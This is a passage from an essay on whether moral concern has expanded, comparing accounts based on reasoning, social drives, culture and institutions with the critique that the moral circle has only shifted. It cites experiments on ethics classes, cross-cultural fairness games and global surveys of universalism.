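where B is what reasoning well adds to a person's expected offspring and C is what occasional help to strangers takes away. Singer does not write it as a formula, but he does admit the condition behind it: if selection could easily have separated the ability from the concern, it would have done so.

This weakens the drives account less than he supposes. Selection could hardly have removed tenderness towards helpless creatures without making people worse parents, so sympathy, like reasoning, can extend to strangers as a by-product of something valuable. His evidence that such help exists also fits both explanations, since blood donors could have acted from sympathy or from principle. When he wrote, more than a million people a year gave blood in Britain without pay and without learning who received it, and fewer than 2% of the donors Richard Titmuss surveyed gave a self-interested reason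 for starting.

### Smith's earthquake and Bloom's spotlight

A stronger case for reason starts from how little people feel about distant suffering. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith imagined a humane European hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. The man would express his sorrow, reflect on the uncertainty of life, perhaps wonder about the effect on trade, and then go about his business. He would lie awake all night if he expected to lose his little finger the next day, but he would sleep soundly after the deaths of a hundred million people he had never seen.

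Smith then asked whether this man would let the hundred million die to save his finger, and thought that even the worst villain would not consider it. Smith argued that the man had too little fellow-feeling for it to stop him. He credited "reason, principle, conscience" instead, which he pictured as an impartial judge inside each person.

Byrnes's imagined button calls for the same refusal, but he explains it differently. He says the thought of the aliens' suffering hurts, whereas Smith thinks such hurt is too weak to overcome a strong selfish wish. Smith still gives his judge a motive, saying that people at such moments are moved by a love of what is honourable and of the dignity of their own character. That love looks much like an inward form of the wish for approval, which is itself a social drive. Smith's example also concerns only restraint, because the man refuses to destroy China to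 save his finger but nothing in the story makes him send help.

The psychologist Paul Bloom reached a similar conclusion in *Against Empathy* (2016). By "empathy" he means feeling what one believes another person feels, which is narrower than empathic concern. He compares it to a spotlight that picks out one person, usually somebody nearby, appealing or familiar, and leaves everyone else in the dark. He cites a 1995 study by Batson and colleagues about a seriously ill ten-year-old girl waiting for treatment. Participants who first imagined her feelings were more willing to move her ahead of other children, including some in greater need.

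Bloom infers from such narrowness that something else widened the circle. Singer reports Bloom's argument about race in his afterword to the 2011 edition. Babies as young as three months prefer faces of the race they see most often, and the preference is still strong in older children, yet people almost everywhere now accept that apartheid was wrong. Bloom concludes that reasoning must have helped them overcome the early bias. This is an argument by elimination, but it omits other possible explanations, namely contact between groups, changes in the law and conformity. A preference for familiar faces is also compatible with wide concern, which some studies find in young children. Bloom wants people to combine reasoning with compassion, so his evidence counts against shared feeling as a guide but does little to challenge Batson's parental motive.

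### Pinker's mixed account

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker borrowed both of Singer's images to describe two separate causes of the decline in violence. For Pinker, the expanding circle is the growth of sympathy as people read novels and news, travel, and take up other people's points of view. The escalator of reason is the growing use of knowledge and abstract thought in human affairs, which leads people to see cycles of revenge as futile and to stop privileging their own side. The other causes he lists include states that took over the use of force, trade that made other people more valuable alive, and the growing influence of women.

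Pinker gave empathy a limited role. He thought the main growth had been in a "circle of rights", because people can accept a rule against enslaving or torturing anyone even though they can't feel for billions of strangers. Sympathy could still draw attention to a particular group of victims, and he suggested that the spread of reading in the eighteenth century helped start the humanitarian reforms that followed. He also proposed that moral improvement accompanied the rise in abstract reasoning scores during the twentieth century. The two trends did coincide for part of that century, but so did many others, so their timing is weak evidence of a link.

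His account relies on several causes, which makes it more plausible than a single-cause account but harder to test. It also explains a decline in violence rather than a growth in concern for others. A government can stop its subjects from killing one another without making them care more about each other.

### Does argument change what people do?

Singer has collected cases of people who were changed by an argument. Chris Croy, a student at a community college in Missouri, read Singer's 1972 essay on famine relief in an ethics class, along with a reply by John Arthur. Arthur pointed out that Singer's reasoning seemed to require people to give away spare organs, which he expected readers to find too demanding. Croy looked into it, decided that the sacrifice was quite small, and gave a kidney to a stranger. Singer also notes that Henry Spira and Ingrid Newkirk, two leading campaigners for animals,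 traced their awareness of the issue to his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*. But Singer is less likely to hear from readers who were unmoved, so these cases don't show how often arguments change people.

The evidence from moral philosophers is less encouraging. They spend their careers on such arguments, but Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found them no better behaved than other professors on many measures, from charitable giving to stealing library books. Philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to condemn eating meat, but reported eating it about as often.

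That history made Schwitzgebel doubt that a class could change what students eat, but his colleagues Cokelet and Singer expected it to. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, the three tested the question on 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, in 2017. About half the discussion groups read an essay against eating factory-farmed meat, got a link to an optional film with footage of such farms, and debated the subject for 50 minutes. The other groups did the same for charitable giving. The researchers then matched receipts for 13,642 campus food purchases to 495 of the students.

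Among purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a meal, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat ethics groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. In the meat ethics groups, the odds that such a purchase contained meat were 0.78 times what they had been before the discussions. In a questionnaire about a week after the discussions, 43% of the meat ethics students agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The difference was modest, about a third of a standard deviation on the full scale (d = 0.35). Schwitzgebel and colleagues also arranged for students to receive $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, but the same share of voucher users in each group, 10%, chose a meal without meat.

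Argument may not have caused the fall. Every teaching assistant who led a meat ethics group was a vegetarian, and more than half the students had watched at least part of the film. Scientific American reported in *Ethics lesson may hold outside the classroom* that Schwitzgebel ranked rational argument as the least likely cause, while his co-authors thought it played a bigger role.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tried to separate these influences in a 2019 follow-up, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). They had 730 students read the same essay, showed the film to about half of them, and used some teaching assistants who ate meat. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and seeing the film made no detectable difference. Opinions moved even in classes where the teaching assistant had disclosed not being a vegetarian. The share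 of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42% among the 113 students with receipts, but stayed constant among 226 students who had not taken the classes.

The film was therefore not needed to change opinions. Whether it helped change behaviour is less clear, because the fall in meat purchases may have been larger among those who saw it and the sample was small. Schwitzgebel and colleagues calculated that they had only about an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the first one, and the pandemic ended their plan to follow students for longer. They also describe a study by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante of 215 students in ten economics classes. Half the classes heard about the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet, and the rest heard about economic inequality. In the classes that heard about meat, the share of purchases containing meat fell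 from about 58% to 54%, then returned to roughly 58% by the end of the academic year. In the other classes, it stayed roughly constant.

Experiments on donations mostly use Singer's shallow pond argument. Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to let a small child drown to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet few people condemn failing to give a similar sum to save a child abroad. In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) added a debunking argument, which explains the preference for nearby victims as a product of evolution. Kahane notes in *Evolution and Impartiality* that such arguments aim to show that a belief is unjustified and leave open whether it is false. Together, the two arguments persuaded people to give, and their effect did not differ significantly from that of a proven emotional appeal with a picture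 of a single child.

This is better evidence for reasoning than the first meat study, because readers had no vegetarian teacher to please and no film to watch. But the argument includes a drowning child, so it is not free of emotion. Chicago Policy Review's *Want to Spark Charity?* (2020) concludes that reasoning need not weaken an emotional appeal, and adds that its long-term effects still need study. *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* (Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath, 2025) describes the evidence on rational appeals and moral behaviour as inconclusive. Arguments can change what some people do for a few weeks, which makes Singer's mechanism possible, but a historical change lasting generations would need something to keep repeating the argument.

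### Consistency can narrow concern too

The pond argument works by showing readers that they hold three beliefs that cannot all be true:

1. It is wrong to let the child in the pond drown to save a pair of shoes.
2. Failing to save a distant child at a similar cost is no different morally.
3. It is not wrong to keep the money.

Giving up any one of them removes the contradiction. Singer concedes this about his own arguments. A reader can avoid his conclusion about famine by saying that it is permissible to let the child drown, or his conclusion about animals by saying that racism and sexism are not wrong. *Singer, Sociobiology, and Values* (Rottschaefer and Martinsen, 1984) had made the same objection three decades earlier, on the grounds that a circle of any size can be consistent, including one that contains only white Anglo-Saxon men.

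There is a hint of this in the Riverside experiment, where an argument for wider concern moved students' intentions in the wrong direction. The charity groups had read an article by Singer against spending money on luxuries, and they were then less inclined than the meat ethics groups to say that they would avoid such spending (d = −0.25). Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the students may have resented the challenge or simply realized how many of their pleasures counted as luxuries.

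Singer's main reply is that arguing before an audience favors wider principles. He relies on the economist Gunnar Myrdal, whose *An American Dilemma* (1944) described how public debate put pressure on white Americans' beliefs about race. Myrdal observed that in any such debate somebody appeals to principles about all human beings, because every group in the society already accepts them, and that the narrower principles gradually lose ground. Singer thinks this has happened, less intensely, throughout history. His reply explains why reasoning would widen concern, but only where the disputants share wide principles and have to answer one another. Abolitionists could appeal to scripture and natural rights because their opponents professed both. A ruling group that never has to answer to the people it excludes could keep its concern narrow for centuries without being inconsistent.

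Singer's defenders can also say that narrowing concern is usually harder to accept than extending it, since few people would say it is permissible to let the child drown. But their certainty about the child looks like the alarm that Mencius described, so a social drive seems to keep them from giving up this premise while argument changes the others. Debunking the preference for nearby victims does not remove this dependence on a social drive. If an evolutionary explanation weakens that preference, a similar one might weaken the belief that anyone must rescue the child in the pond.

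In his 2011 afterword, Singer withdrew part of his original argument. He had presented equal consideration as what remains when people drop every moral claim they cannot support. He now accepted that "my interests are no more important than yours" is itself a moral claim, and that someone could reject his conclusion without inconsistency. He became more open to the view of Henry Sidgwick and Derek Parfit that some moral truths are objective. If they are right, careful thinkers should tend to agree on wide concern, for much the same reason they agree on arithmetic.

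The best historical evidence for such agreement is the golden rule, which Singer finds in Jewish, Christian, Confucian and Indian teaching. The rule covers how to treat others but doesn't specify who counts as one of them. Leviticus commands the Israelites to love their neighbours as themselves, but also allows them to keep foreigners as slaves for life and pass them on to their sons. The Stoics, however, went further and spoke of a community of all rational beings. Agreement on fairness within a group is therefore much easier to find in the historical record than agreement on where the group ends.

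### A reasoner with no care to begin with

David Hume wrote in 1739 that reason is the slave of the passions, and that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. On this view, someone who cares about nobody can follow every step of Singer's argument without being moved by its conclusion, because he is consistent as long as he is indifferent to everyone.

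Singer agrees that reason cannot produce action without some desire, but he argues that reasoning can create a desire of its own. People built cars for transport and then found they enjoyed driving. Similarly, people who reasoned impartially to satisfy their neighbours found they wanted to live by the results. He cites the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find inconsistency among their beliefs, or between their beliefs and actions, uncomfortable and try to reduce it, much as hunger leads them to eat.

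Festinger also observed that people can reduce the discomfort in several ways, such as adopting a convenient false belief or not thinking about the subject. Singer adds that an egoist need not be inconsistent, since he can argue impartially in public to get what he wants. Singer says most people do not live like this because they have too much natural sympathy and too many emotional ties to their community. This explanation relies on the social drives again. Singer's later belief in objective moral truth does not change this, because he accepts Parfit's view that a person can have a reason to act and remain unmoved by it.

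Pinker argued that reasoning will push people towards treating others fairly if they care about their own well-being and live among others who can affect it and can argue back. Someone who wants his neighbours not to harm him cannot persuade them while claiming a right to harm them. This account doesn't require people to be kind at the start, and it could explain truces, contracts and equal rights among people of roughly equal power. But it cannot explain concern for hens or for people not yet born, who can't threaten anyone or argue for themselves, so somebody who already cares about them has to speak for them.

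## Second reply: culture and institutions extended concern

Reasoning, like the social drives, is much older than the wide concern it is supposed to explain. Writers who credit culture and institutions point instead to changes over the past 10,000 years, as bands gave way to villages, states, markets and world religions. They amend premise 3 to say that the social drives made people willing to help, while learned norms determined whom they helped.

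### Tribal instincts and movable boundaries

Richerson, Boyd and Henrich propose in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2003) that humans have "tribal social instincts", which evolved to make them cooperate with others who share their language, dress or rituals, including many non-relatives. A tribe can be loosely organized. The Shoshone of the North American Great Basin foraged in single families for most of the year, yet they kept the peace among themselves over a very large area and cooperated readily with strangers of their own ethnic group. They could also raise war parties of several hundred to contest bison grounds with the Blackfeet.

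Competition between groups could not easily have produced such instincts through genes alone. People move between groups and take their genes with them, which wipes out the differences between groups that selection would need. Customs survive migration better, because newcomers tend to copy the majority and the locals punish those who don't. In highland New Guinea, clans that lost a war often broke up, and most of their members survived and joined other groups. Their genes entered those groups, but their customs presumably did not last. In southern Sudan, Nuer marriage payments helped the Nuer maintain larger tribes and field larger forces than the Dinka. The Nuer expanded rapidly into Dinka territory in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and absorbed many Dinka.

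Richerson and colleagues think that cooperative customs spread in this way and then changed human genes. People who could not follow the rules risked exile, execution or failure to find a mate, so selection favoured shame, a readiness to learn local norms and an attachment to groups with recognizable symbols. They suggest this went on for roughly the last 250,000 years, and they think the social instincts have not changed significantly at the genetic level since farming began. They admit that the hypothesis is controversial. Archaeological evidence supports only weak inferences about how early societies were organized, and the New Guinea records contain little about which customs prevailed.

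If they are right, people are born ready to belong to a tribe, and culture teaches them who is in it, what its members owe one another and how to treat other tribes. Concern can then widen without any change in the drive to belong. Suppose a woman in Siena gives her own welfare a weight of 1, the welfare of each of her people 0.5 and an outsider's 0.05. If she comes to see all Italians as her people, rather than only the Sienese, her concern for a stranger in Naples rises tenfold, although the weights she gives insiders and outsiders haven't changed.

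Real Sienese are loyal to small groups as well as large ones. The city's wards still compete in a horse race, the Palio, under emblems such as the dragon and the giraffe, and Richerson and colleagues report that voluntary contributions to it total half a million dollars. They call devices that engage the same instincts on a larger scale "work-arounds". Armies give recruits identical clothes and haircuts, then divide them into small groups that eat together. According to the historian Benedict Anderson, newspapers let readers assume that millions of people they would never meet shared their understanding of the world. Richerson and colleagues treat the awkwardness of these devices as evidence for the hypothesis, because an army would not need small units, whose loyalties often interfere with its larger goals, if its soldiers could bond directly with 100,000 strangers.

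Work-arounds can also exclude people. White Southerners in the United States had elaborate theories to justify slavery, and those theories were as much a product of shared culture as patriotism is. The hypothesis also explains concern for compatriots much better than concern for animals, since a hen cannot learn a dialect or take part in a ritual. Richerson and Boyd have suggested that universalist ideologies could create a "global village" identity, which might form a basis for concern for all sentient creatures. But hens cannot cooperate or answer for their failures as members of a tribe can, so calling them fellow villagers does not explain why people care about them.

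### How norms of wide concern spread

In *The Cultural Evolution of Extended Benevolence*, the philosopher Andres Luco tries to fill this gap with cultural evolution theory, which describes how socially learned beliefs, norms and practices become more or less common in a population. The theory relies on transmission biases, features of human psychology that make people adopt some ideas more readily than others. A content bias makes people more likely to adopt an idea because of the idea itself, a frequency bias because many people already hold it, and a model bias because the people who hold it are successful or admired.

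Frequency bias can change a society quickly. In a village of 100 people, one person might give up binding girls' feet whatever the others do, another once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. The first person's decision would trigger the second's, which would trigger the third's, until the whole village had stopped. But if the second person had needed two others to stop first, only the first person would have stopped, even though the villagers' attitudes would have been almost identical. Luco notes that such cascades have been used to explain the end of foot-binding in China and the abandonment of female genital cutting in hundreds of African villages. A large change in practice may therefore reflect only a small change in how people feel.

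Governments seem to copy one another too. The political scientist Brian Greenhill studied torture, political imprisonment, disappearances and unlawful killings in 154 countries between 1982 and 2006. He compared each government's record with the average record of its partners in international organizations. After he allowed for income, democracy and trade, a government tended to do better the year after its partners had done better, and worse the year after they had done worse. Copying can explain how respect for rights spread once many governments had adopted it, but it would spread violations just as well.

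Another of Luco's examples hardly involves concern for others. The political scientist Beth Simmons argues that human rights treaties give citizens allies and legal tools, which makes campaigning more likely to succeed. She expects the largest effect in countries partway between autocracy and democracy, where people have suffered repression but now have courts and elections to work with. In those countries, ratifying the UN Convention against Torture was associated with an almost 40% increase in the likelihood of improving by one category on a scale of torture. Luco counts this as a content bias because citizens compare the costs and benefits of reform with those of the status quo, but they could campaign against torture just to protect themselves.

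Sympathy has a larger role in Luco's account of animals. The philosopher Shaun Nichols has proposed that norms against acts that upset people have an advantage in cultural evolution. By the late nineteenth century, laws against blood sports and other cruelty were common in Britain and the rest of Europe, and pet owners had championed them. People had kept pets long before that, so Luco adds a slower change that Jasper and the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin describe. As towns grew, fewer people used animals for labor or slaughtered them, and more people kept them as companions. A survey of Scottish primary school children found that those more attached to their pets were also more concerned about farm and wild animals, although tender-heartedness might well explain both.

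The drives play much the same role in this account as in Byrnes's, and towns, books and pets provide the occasions for sympathy. Like Singer, Luco also allows that wide concern may be a by-product of something that evolved for other reasons, in his case the transmission biases. He compares it to the fall in birth rates in rich countries, where people have fewer children because they imitate successful professionals who have few.

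For evidence that contact widens sympathy, Luco turns to Welzel's work on the World Values Survey. Welzel uses the term "emancipative values" for support for free choice and equal opportunity, the attitudes whose growth went with stronger legal rights. In samples of 60 to 80 societies, he tested how well different resources predicted them:

| Measure | Share of the variation in emancipative values it explains |
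|---|---|
| GDP per person | 57% |
| Average years of schooling | 64% |
| Internet access | 67% |

Luco reads the internet-access figure as a sign that communication brings people into contact, which lets them see one another's point of view. But the three shares total 188%, which is possible only because the rich, well-schooled and connected societies are largely the same ones, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the effect is due to contact rather than money or education. Welzel found the same pattern when he measured resources earlier than values, which makes it less likely that values produced the wealth. A sequence from resources to values to law is therefore plausible, but an earlier cause could still have driven each step.

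### Concern as a conditional response

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Buchanan and Powell doubt that transmission biases can explain why norms of wide concern became common. They also reject the view that humans are "hard-wired" for tribalism. Their alternative starts with the water flea. Some species grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators as they develop. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so it is worth having only where predators are common.

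Buchanan and Powell think that hostility and indifference to outsiders develop when people grow up with cues that used to signal danger from other groups, such as infectious disease, violence and competition for scarce resources. Stories about outsiders can have the same effect as meeting them. Where such cues are rare, people can gain trade, allies and marriage partners by being more open. Concern varies by degrees, so Buchanan and Powell suggest thinking of it as a dial that adjusts to local circumstances.

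They describe this trade-off in words, but it can also be written as a rule. Avoiding a stranger pays when

p × L > (1 − p) × G

where p is the chance that the stranger is dangerous, L is the loss from trusting a dangerous one, and G is the gain from dealing with a harmless one. Avoidance therefore pays whenever p is greater than G / (L + G). If misplaced trust costs 20 times what a good exchange brings, people should avoid strangers as soon as the chance of danger exceeds about 5%. If police, courts and hospitals reduce that cost to twice the gain, they should do so only when it exceeds one in three. Sznycer and colleagues reached the opposite default, generosity to strangers, because they assumed that missing a good partner costs more than wasting some help. On the conditional theory, neither default holds everywhere, and people's surroundings determine which mistake is worse.

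This account predicts that wide concern will be common and stable only where disease, conflict and scarcity are low and institutions make it safe and profitable to deal with strangers. Buchanan and Powell call it a "luxury good" for this reason. It should shrink when danger returns, or when people believe that it has, because they act on their own estimate of p. A society that becomes safer should change slowly, because the cues act during development and children who grew up in safety have to replace adults who did not. Inherited norms can slow this change further. Buchanan and Powell cite the American South, where a culture of honour brought by livestock herders outlasted the lawless conditions that had made it useful.

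Their evidence is broad but mostly indirect. The biologists Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill found that in-group loyalty and suspicion of outsiders are stronger in populations with more infectious disease. Movements against slavery and for animals became widespread in roughly the middle of the eighteenth century, when productivity began to rise in Britain and western Europe. But that is close to a single case, because the same countries went through all these changes together.

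The long history of vegetarianism among Jains, Hindus and Buddhists is an exception that is hard to fit with the theory. Buchanan and Powell reply that these believers may have avoided meat to escape the cycle of reincarnation, without granting animals any moral status of their own. That may be true of many of them, but unless it is true of nearly all, concern for animals took hold centuries ago among people who lived with famine and epidemics, contrary to the theory.

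Sauer (2019) accepts much of Buchanan and Powell's theory but argues that, if it is right, so are the pessimists it was meant to refute. If inclusion works only in favourable conditions, it is unrealistic under harsh ones, where it matters most. Buchanan and Powell can reply that people are able to change their conditions, as they did with sanitation and the rule of law. This is a good answer to the claim that moral progress is impossible, but it gives less support to the argument from the expanding circle, because premise 4 requires care that persists under threat.

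The theory also explains tolerance more easily than care. The rule above gives people a reason to trade with a stranger, but no reason to protect a hen. Buchanan and Powell acknowledge that friendly relations between prehistoric groups would have rested on strategic self-interest, and that people still favour their own group even when they are not hostile to others. They therefore add a capacity called "open-ended normativity", which lets people examine and revise their moral rules. Safe conditions allow people to use this capacity, and campaigners then use arguments, pictures and stories to change minds. Buchanan and Powell find the case of animals especially encouraging because the pressure for reform came entirely from outside the suffering group. Their theory thus combines parts of both rival theories with an account of when reasoning and sympathy are likely to succeed.

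Buchanan and Powell also consider the possibility that culture narrowed moral concern before widening it. If the earliest humans lived in tiny, isolated families, anyone they met was probably a relative, so a disposition to help everybody would not have put them at a disadvantage. Once groups grew and began to compete, those whose customs separated "us" from "them" would have prevailed. In that case, later expansion would partly have removed a barrier that culture had built, much as Darwin imagined. But they think the evidence favours the usual account, in which early humans already lived in rival groups. Chimpanzees do so now, and bonobos seem to have evolved to be peaceful after the two species separated.

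### Markets, religion and fairness to strangers

If kindness to strangers came from ancient instincts alone, people everywhere should treat an anonymous partner about equally well, but if it came from norms, treatment should vary across societies with the institutions that depend on dealing with strangers. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) tested these predictions with 2,148 people from 15 populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya, and wage workers in Missouri and Accra, Ghana.

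Participants played up to three games, with a day's local wage at stake. In the simplest, the Dictator Game, one player divides the money with an anonymous partner, who has to accept the result. In the Ultimatum Game, the partner decides in advance which offers to reject, and a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing. The third game adds an observer who can pay to punish a stingy player. The researchers measured each community's involvement in markets by the share of calories its households bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. The share was 0% among the Hadza and 100% in Accra and Missouri.

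Offers were higher by about 2 to 3.4 percent of the stake for every 20-percentage-point increase in the share of calories that were bought. That amounts to a difference of 10 to 17 points between buying no food and buying all of it. The association held after controlling for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size, so it does not simply reflect the generosity of richer people. Christians and Muslims offered 6 to 10 points more than people who followed a tribal religion or none. Larger communities also punished unfair offers more. Henrich and colleagues had predicted this because they expected gossip and reputation to control behaviour less well where people do not all know one another.

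The finding on religion is the weaker of the two. In the main analysis of the Dictator Game, it was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The sample also allowed few comparisons, since everyone questioned in eight of the 15 populations was Christian or Muslim. The finding on markets is firmer, but markets may have grown more easily where people already treated strangers fairly. The games also measured fairness with money towards another participant, and people might learn that through trade without coming to care about famine abroad. Even so, people with much the same instincts behaved differently, which counts against the idea that instincts misfiring in large societies are the whole explanation. Henrich and colleagues conclude that such fairness is "not solely" the product of innate psychology, so the drives may still contribute to it.

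### Kinship, democracy and universalism

In 2019 the economist Jonathan Schulz and colleagues, including Henrich, argued that the medieval Western Church broke up Europe's extended families by forbidding marriage between cousins and other relatives. In their account, people who could no longer depend on a clan had to deal with outsiders, and over the centuries they became more individualistic and more willing to trust and cooperate with strangers. To test this, the researchers compared 24 psychological measures with historical data on kinship and on how long populations had lived under the Church.

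The places longest under the Church also acquired cities, universities and eventually great wealth, any of which might have produced the same psychology. Schulz and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing regions within Europe as well as countries, and by comparing children of immigrants who grew up in the same country but whose parents came from different backgrounds. These comparisons remove many differences between nations, but they cannot fully separate the effects of the marriage rules from those of everything else the Church brought, such as parishes, monasteries and schools.

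*Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) measures more directly how people weigh strangers against those close to them. As part of the Gallup World Poll, interviewers in 60 countries asked 63,788 people to divide an imaginary $1,000, or its local equivalent, between two other people. One was a random stranger from their own country, and the other was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or somebody of the same religion or ethnic background. Another question asked them to divide the money between a compatriot and a person from anywhere in the world. The interviewers said that both recipients had the same standard of living, so neither needed the money more.

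About 26% of the survey's respondents split the money equally every time, while 17% gave strangers no more than a fifth of it. The average share given to strangers ranged from around 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. Countries with tighter kinship networks were much less universalist, as Schulz and colleagues would expect. But the rich countries of the West were not unusually universalist, and across all countries, income per person was slightly negatively correlated with universalism. The survey therefore supports the link between loose kinship and concern for strangers, but not the idea that this history made Western people unusually impartial.

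The income result is also hard to square with the luxury-good theory, since Ethiopians ranked first for universalism and the theory says that security and abundance widen concern. Buchanan and Powell could reply that the conditions they have in mind include peace, health and institutions, which income measures poorly. Democracy did predict universalism in the survey, which fits that reply. The survey questions also measured something different from the games that Henrich and colleagues used. Dividing money between a friend and a stranger shows how much more one matters to the respondent than the other, but not how much either matters. Someone who would give them half his savings and someone who would give them nothing could both split the money equally.

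Cappelen and colleagues examined the effect of democracy with two comparisons that avoid some of the problems of comparing whole countries. The first compared people of different ages within a country, who had spent different amounts of their lives under democratic government, and adjusted for the general effect of age. The second compared immigrants living in the same country who had come from more or less democratic ones. In both, people with more experience of democracy tended to be more universalist. Neither comparison is conclusive, because emigrants are not typical of the countries they leave and democracies differ from autocracies in many ways. Together they are still better evidence that institutions affect concern than any correlation across 60 countries.

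The survey gives weaker support for the step from attitudes to law. Universalists were more likely to favour immigration, aid to poor people abroad and protection of the global environment. But universalism explained very little of the variation in these views in low- and middle-income countries, and among rich countries the correlations were twice as large in the West as elsewhere. People may give strangers an equal share without connecting that choice to what governments should do.

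The games and the survey didn't cover animals, but a 2023 study of 36 countries by the psychologist Kelly Kirkland and colleagues did. It measured how much moral concern people said they felt for beings ranging from their families to animals and plants. Moral circles were smaller among people who trusted others less, or who thought their society was breaking down or very unequal. Measured income inequality was not linked to the size of people's moral circles. This fits the prediction that concern depends on the conditions people believe they live in, although people who care about few others may also be quicker to think that society is breaking down.

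### What differences between societies can prove

Variation of this kind shows that culture matters, but it doesn't show that the drives do nothing. Suppose that concern for strangers is the product of two quantities:

concern = D × C

where D is the strength of the social drives and C is how far local culture directs them towards strangers. If D is 1 in every society while C ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, culture explains all of the variation between societies. Yet if D were 0, there would be no concern in any of them. A comparison among human societies cannot reveal the effect of something that all humans share.

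Chimpanzees raised by humans learn many human behaviours but never become full members of a human community, and Richerson and colleagues conclude that some of what people bring to social life must be innate. In the global survey, women and younger people were more universalist in almost every country, by similar amounts in rich and poor countries. Because this pattern recurs across such different cultures, it may have an innate source, but it may also come from experiences that women and young people share in most societies.

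An earlier version of the survey paper, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden's *Moral Universalism* (2022), points the other way. It attributes nearly all of the variation in universalism to people's moral views about how to treat different kinds of relationship. A respondent who gave most of the money to his brother usually thought this was right, so he was not simply failing to live up to an impartial ideal. This suggests that norms explain much of the variation, although a person's moral views may themselves come from strong feelings for his family.

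The role of wealth is the hardest to determine. Wealth may give people the security to care about outsiders, or trust in strangers may have helped their countries grow rich. Buchanan and Powell think the influence runs both ways, with insecurity causing hostility and hostility making life less secure. This is plausible, but a correlation between wealth and wide concern would then appear whichever came first. Studies that follow people through a change in their institutions can better separate the two effects, and the comparisons of age groups and migrants begin to do this.

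If culture sets C, it can lower C as well as raise it. Buchanan and Powell report that a manual in Nazi Germany instructed schoolteachers to teach the Golden Rule and to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades. The pupils presumably had the same social drives as their parents and learned the same rule, but applied to a smaller group. Those who credit culture therefore have to show that it has moved the boundary outwards more than inwards.

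## Third reply: the boundary moved but did not widen overall

Whether the moral circle has widened overall depends on which beings a historian counts. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *The Narrowing Circle*, argues that histories of moral expansion count the beings people have let in and define away those they have shut out. Historians call it progress when slaves or foreigners gain moral concern, but record no loss when gods or the dead lose it, on the grounds that gods do not exist and the dead feel nothing. This way of counting could never show the circle shrinking. Gwern asks whether "shifting circle" would be a better name, and thinks a clear expansion appears only if the story starts about five centuries ago.

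### What has dropped out

Gods are Gwern's most striking example. In Herodotus, the god Pan meets a messenger on the road and scolds him because his city has neglected its sacrifices. The messenger tells the city's legislature, which listens respectfully and makes amends. Greek cities also consulted oracles on matters of state and filled the temple precinct at Delphi with gifts.

It is less clear that worshippers felt compassion for Pan. They wanted favours and feared punishment, and Gwern describes some sacrifices as bribes. Sacrificing for those reasons is closer to paying tax to a king than to pulling a child back from a well. Gods were inside the moral circle in that their wishes counted, but this is poor evidence that compassion once reached further than it does now.

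Ancestors are a stronger example. Around the eastern Mediterranean, families gave dead relatives food and water through tubes set into their graves. In the early twentieth century, a Nigerian chief said land belonged to a vast family with many dead members, few living ones and countless unborn. Today many people cannot name their great-grandparents, and dealers once ground Egyptian mummies into brown paint.

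Greeks and Romans believed that a dead ancestor accepted offerings only from his own descendants, and men wanted sons partly so that someone would look after their souls. Tending the dead was concern for one's own line, mixed with self-interest. Its decline is a loss near the centre of the moral circle, which fits the evidence that looser kinship goes with more equal treatment of strangers. A man who stops tending his grandfather's grave and starts sending money to a famine appeal has moved his concern, but nobody can measure whether it has grown overall.

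The chief's remark about the unborn also matters because the argument from moral expansion relies heavily on people not yet born. Gwern suspects that rich societies care less about their descendants than farming societies did, citing low birth rates, public debt and the depletion of resources, but admits that the evidence either way is weak. Birth rates are an especially poor measure, since a couple may have only one child in order to do more for it.

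Sacred animals are a weaker example. Snakes lost some protection when people stopped thinking them holy, but that protection had depended on a link to a god and had covered only a few species. Medieval courts sometimes tried and acquitted rats and insects, but this isn't obviously a sign of kindness. Gwern also mentions intensive farming, although *The Moral Circle is not a Circle*, a reply to the essay, notes that most people had little concern for farm animals before intensive farming began.

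Prisoners are harder to judge. Gwern cites an estimate that at least 50,000 American men wake up in solitary confinement each day, and a Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in American detention in 2008. These figures show how little concern prisoners get now, but showing a decline would require comparable figures for older prisons. The history of judicial torture is better evidence against a steady trend. Some northern European peoples used little torture before Roman rule, a lot under it and little afterwards. Their rulers resumed it when they revived Roman law, and later gave it up.

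### A change of belief or a loss of concern?

The obvious reply about the gods is that people changed their minds about a fact. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who thought that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them. Lewis considered this an advance in knowledge but not in morals, just as a man isn't humane for putting away his mousetraps when he thinks the house has no mice. Gwern uses the point to argue that the end of witch trials wasn't a moral gain, but the same reasoning implies that abandoning the gods wasn't a moral loss.

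The distinction can be put as a product:

treatment = P × W

P is how likely people think it is that a being exists and that they can help or harm it, and W is how much they would care about it if both were true. An atheist's P for Pan is zero, so he makes no sacrifices to Pan, however high his W is. The empty temples therefore don't show whether W has fallen. To find a real narrowing, we have to look for cases where treatment got worse while P stayed about the same.

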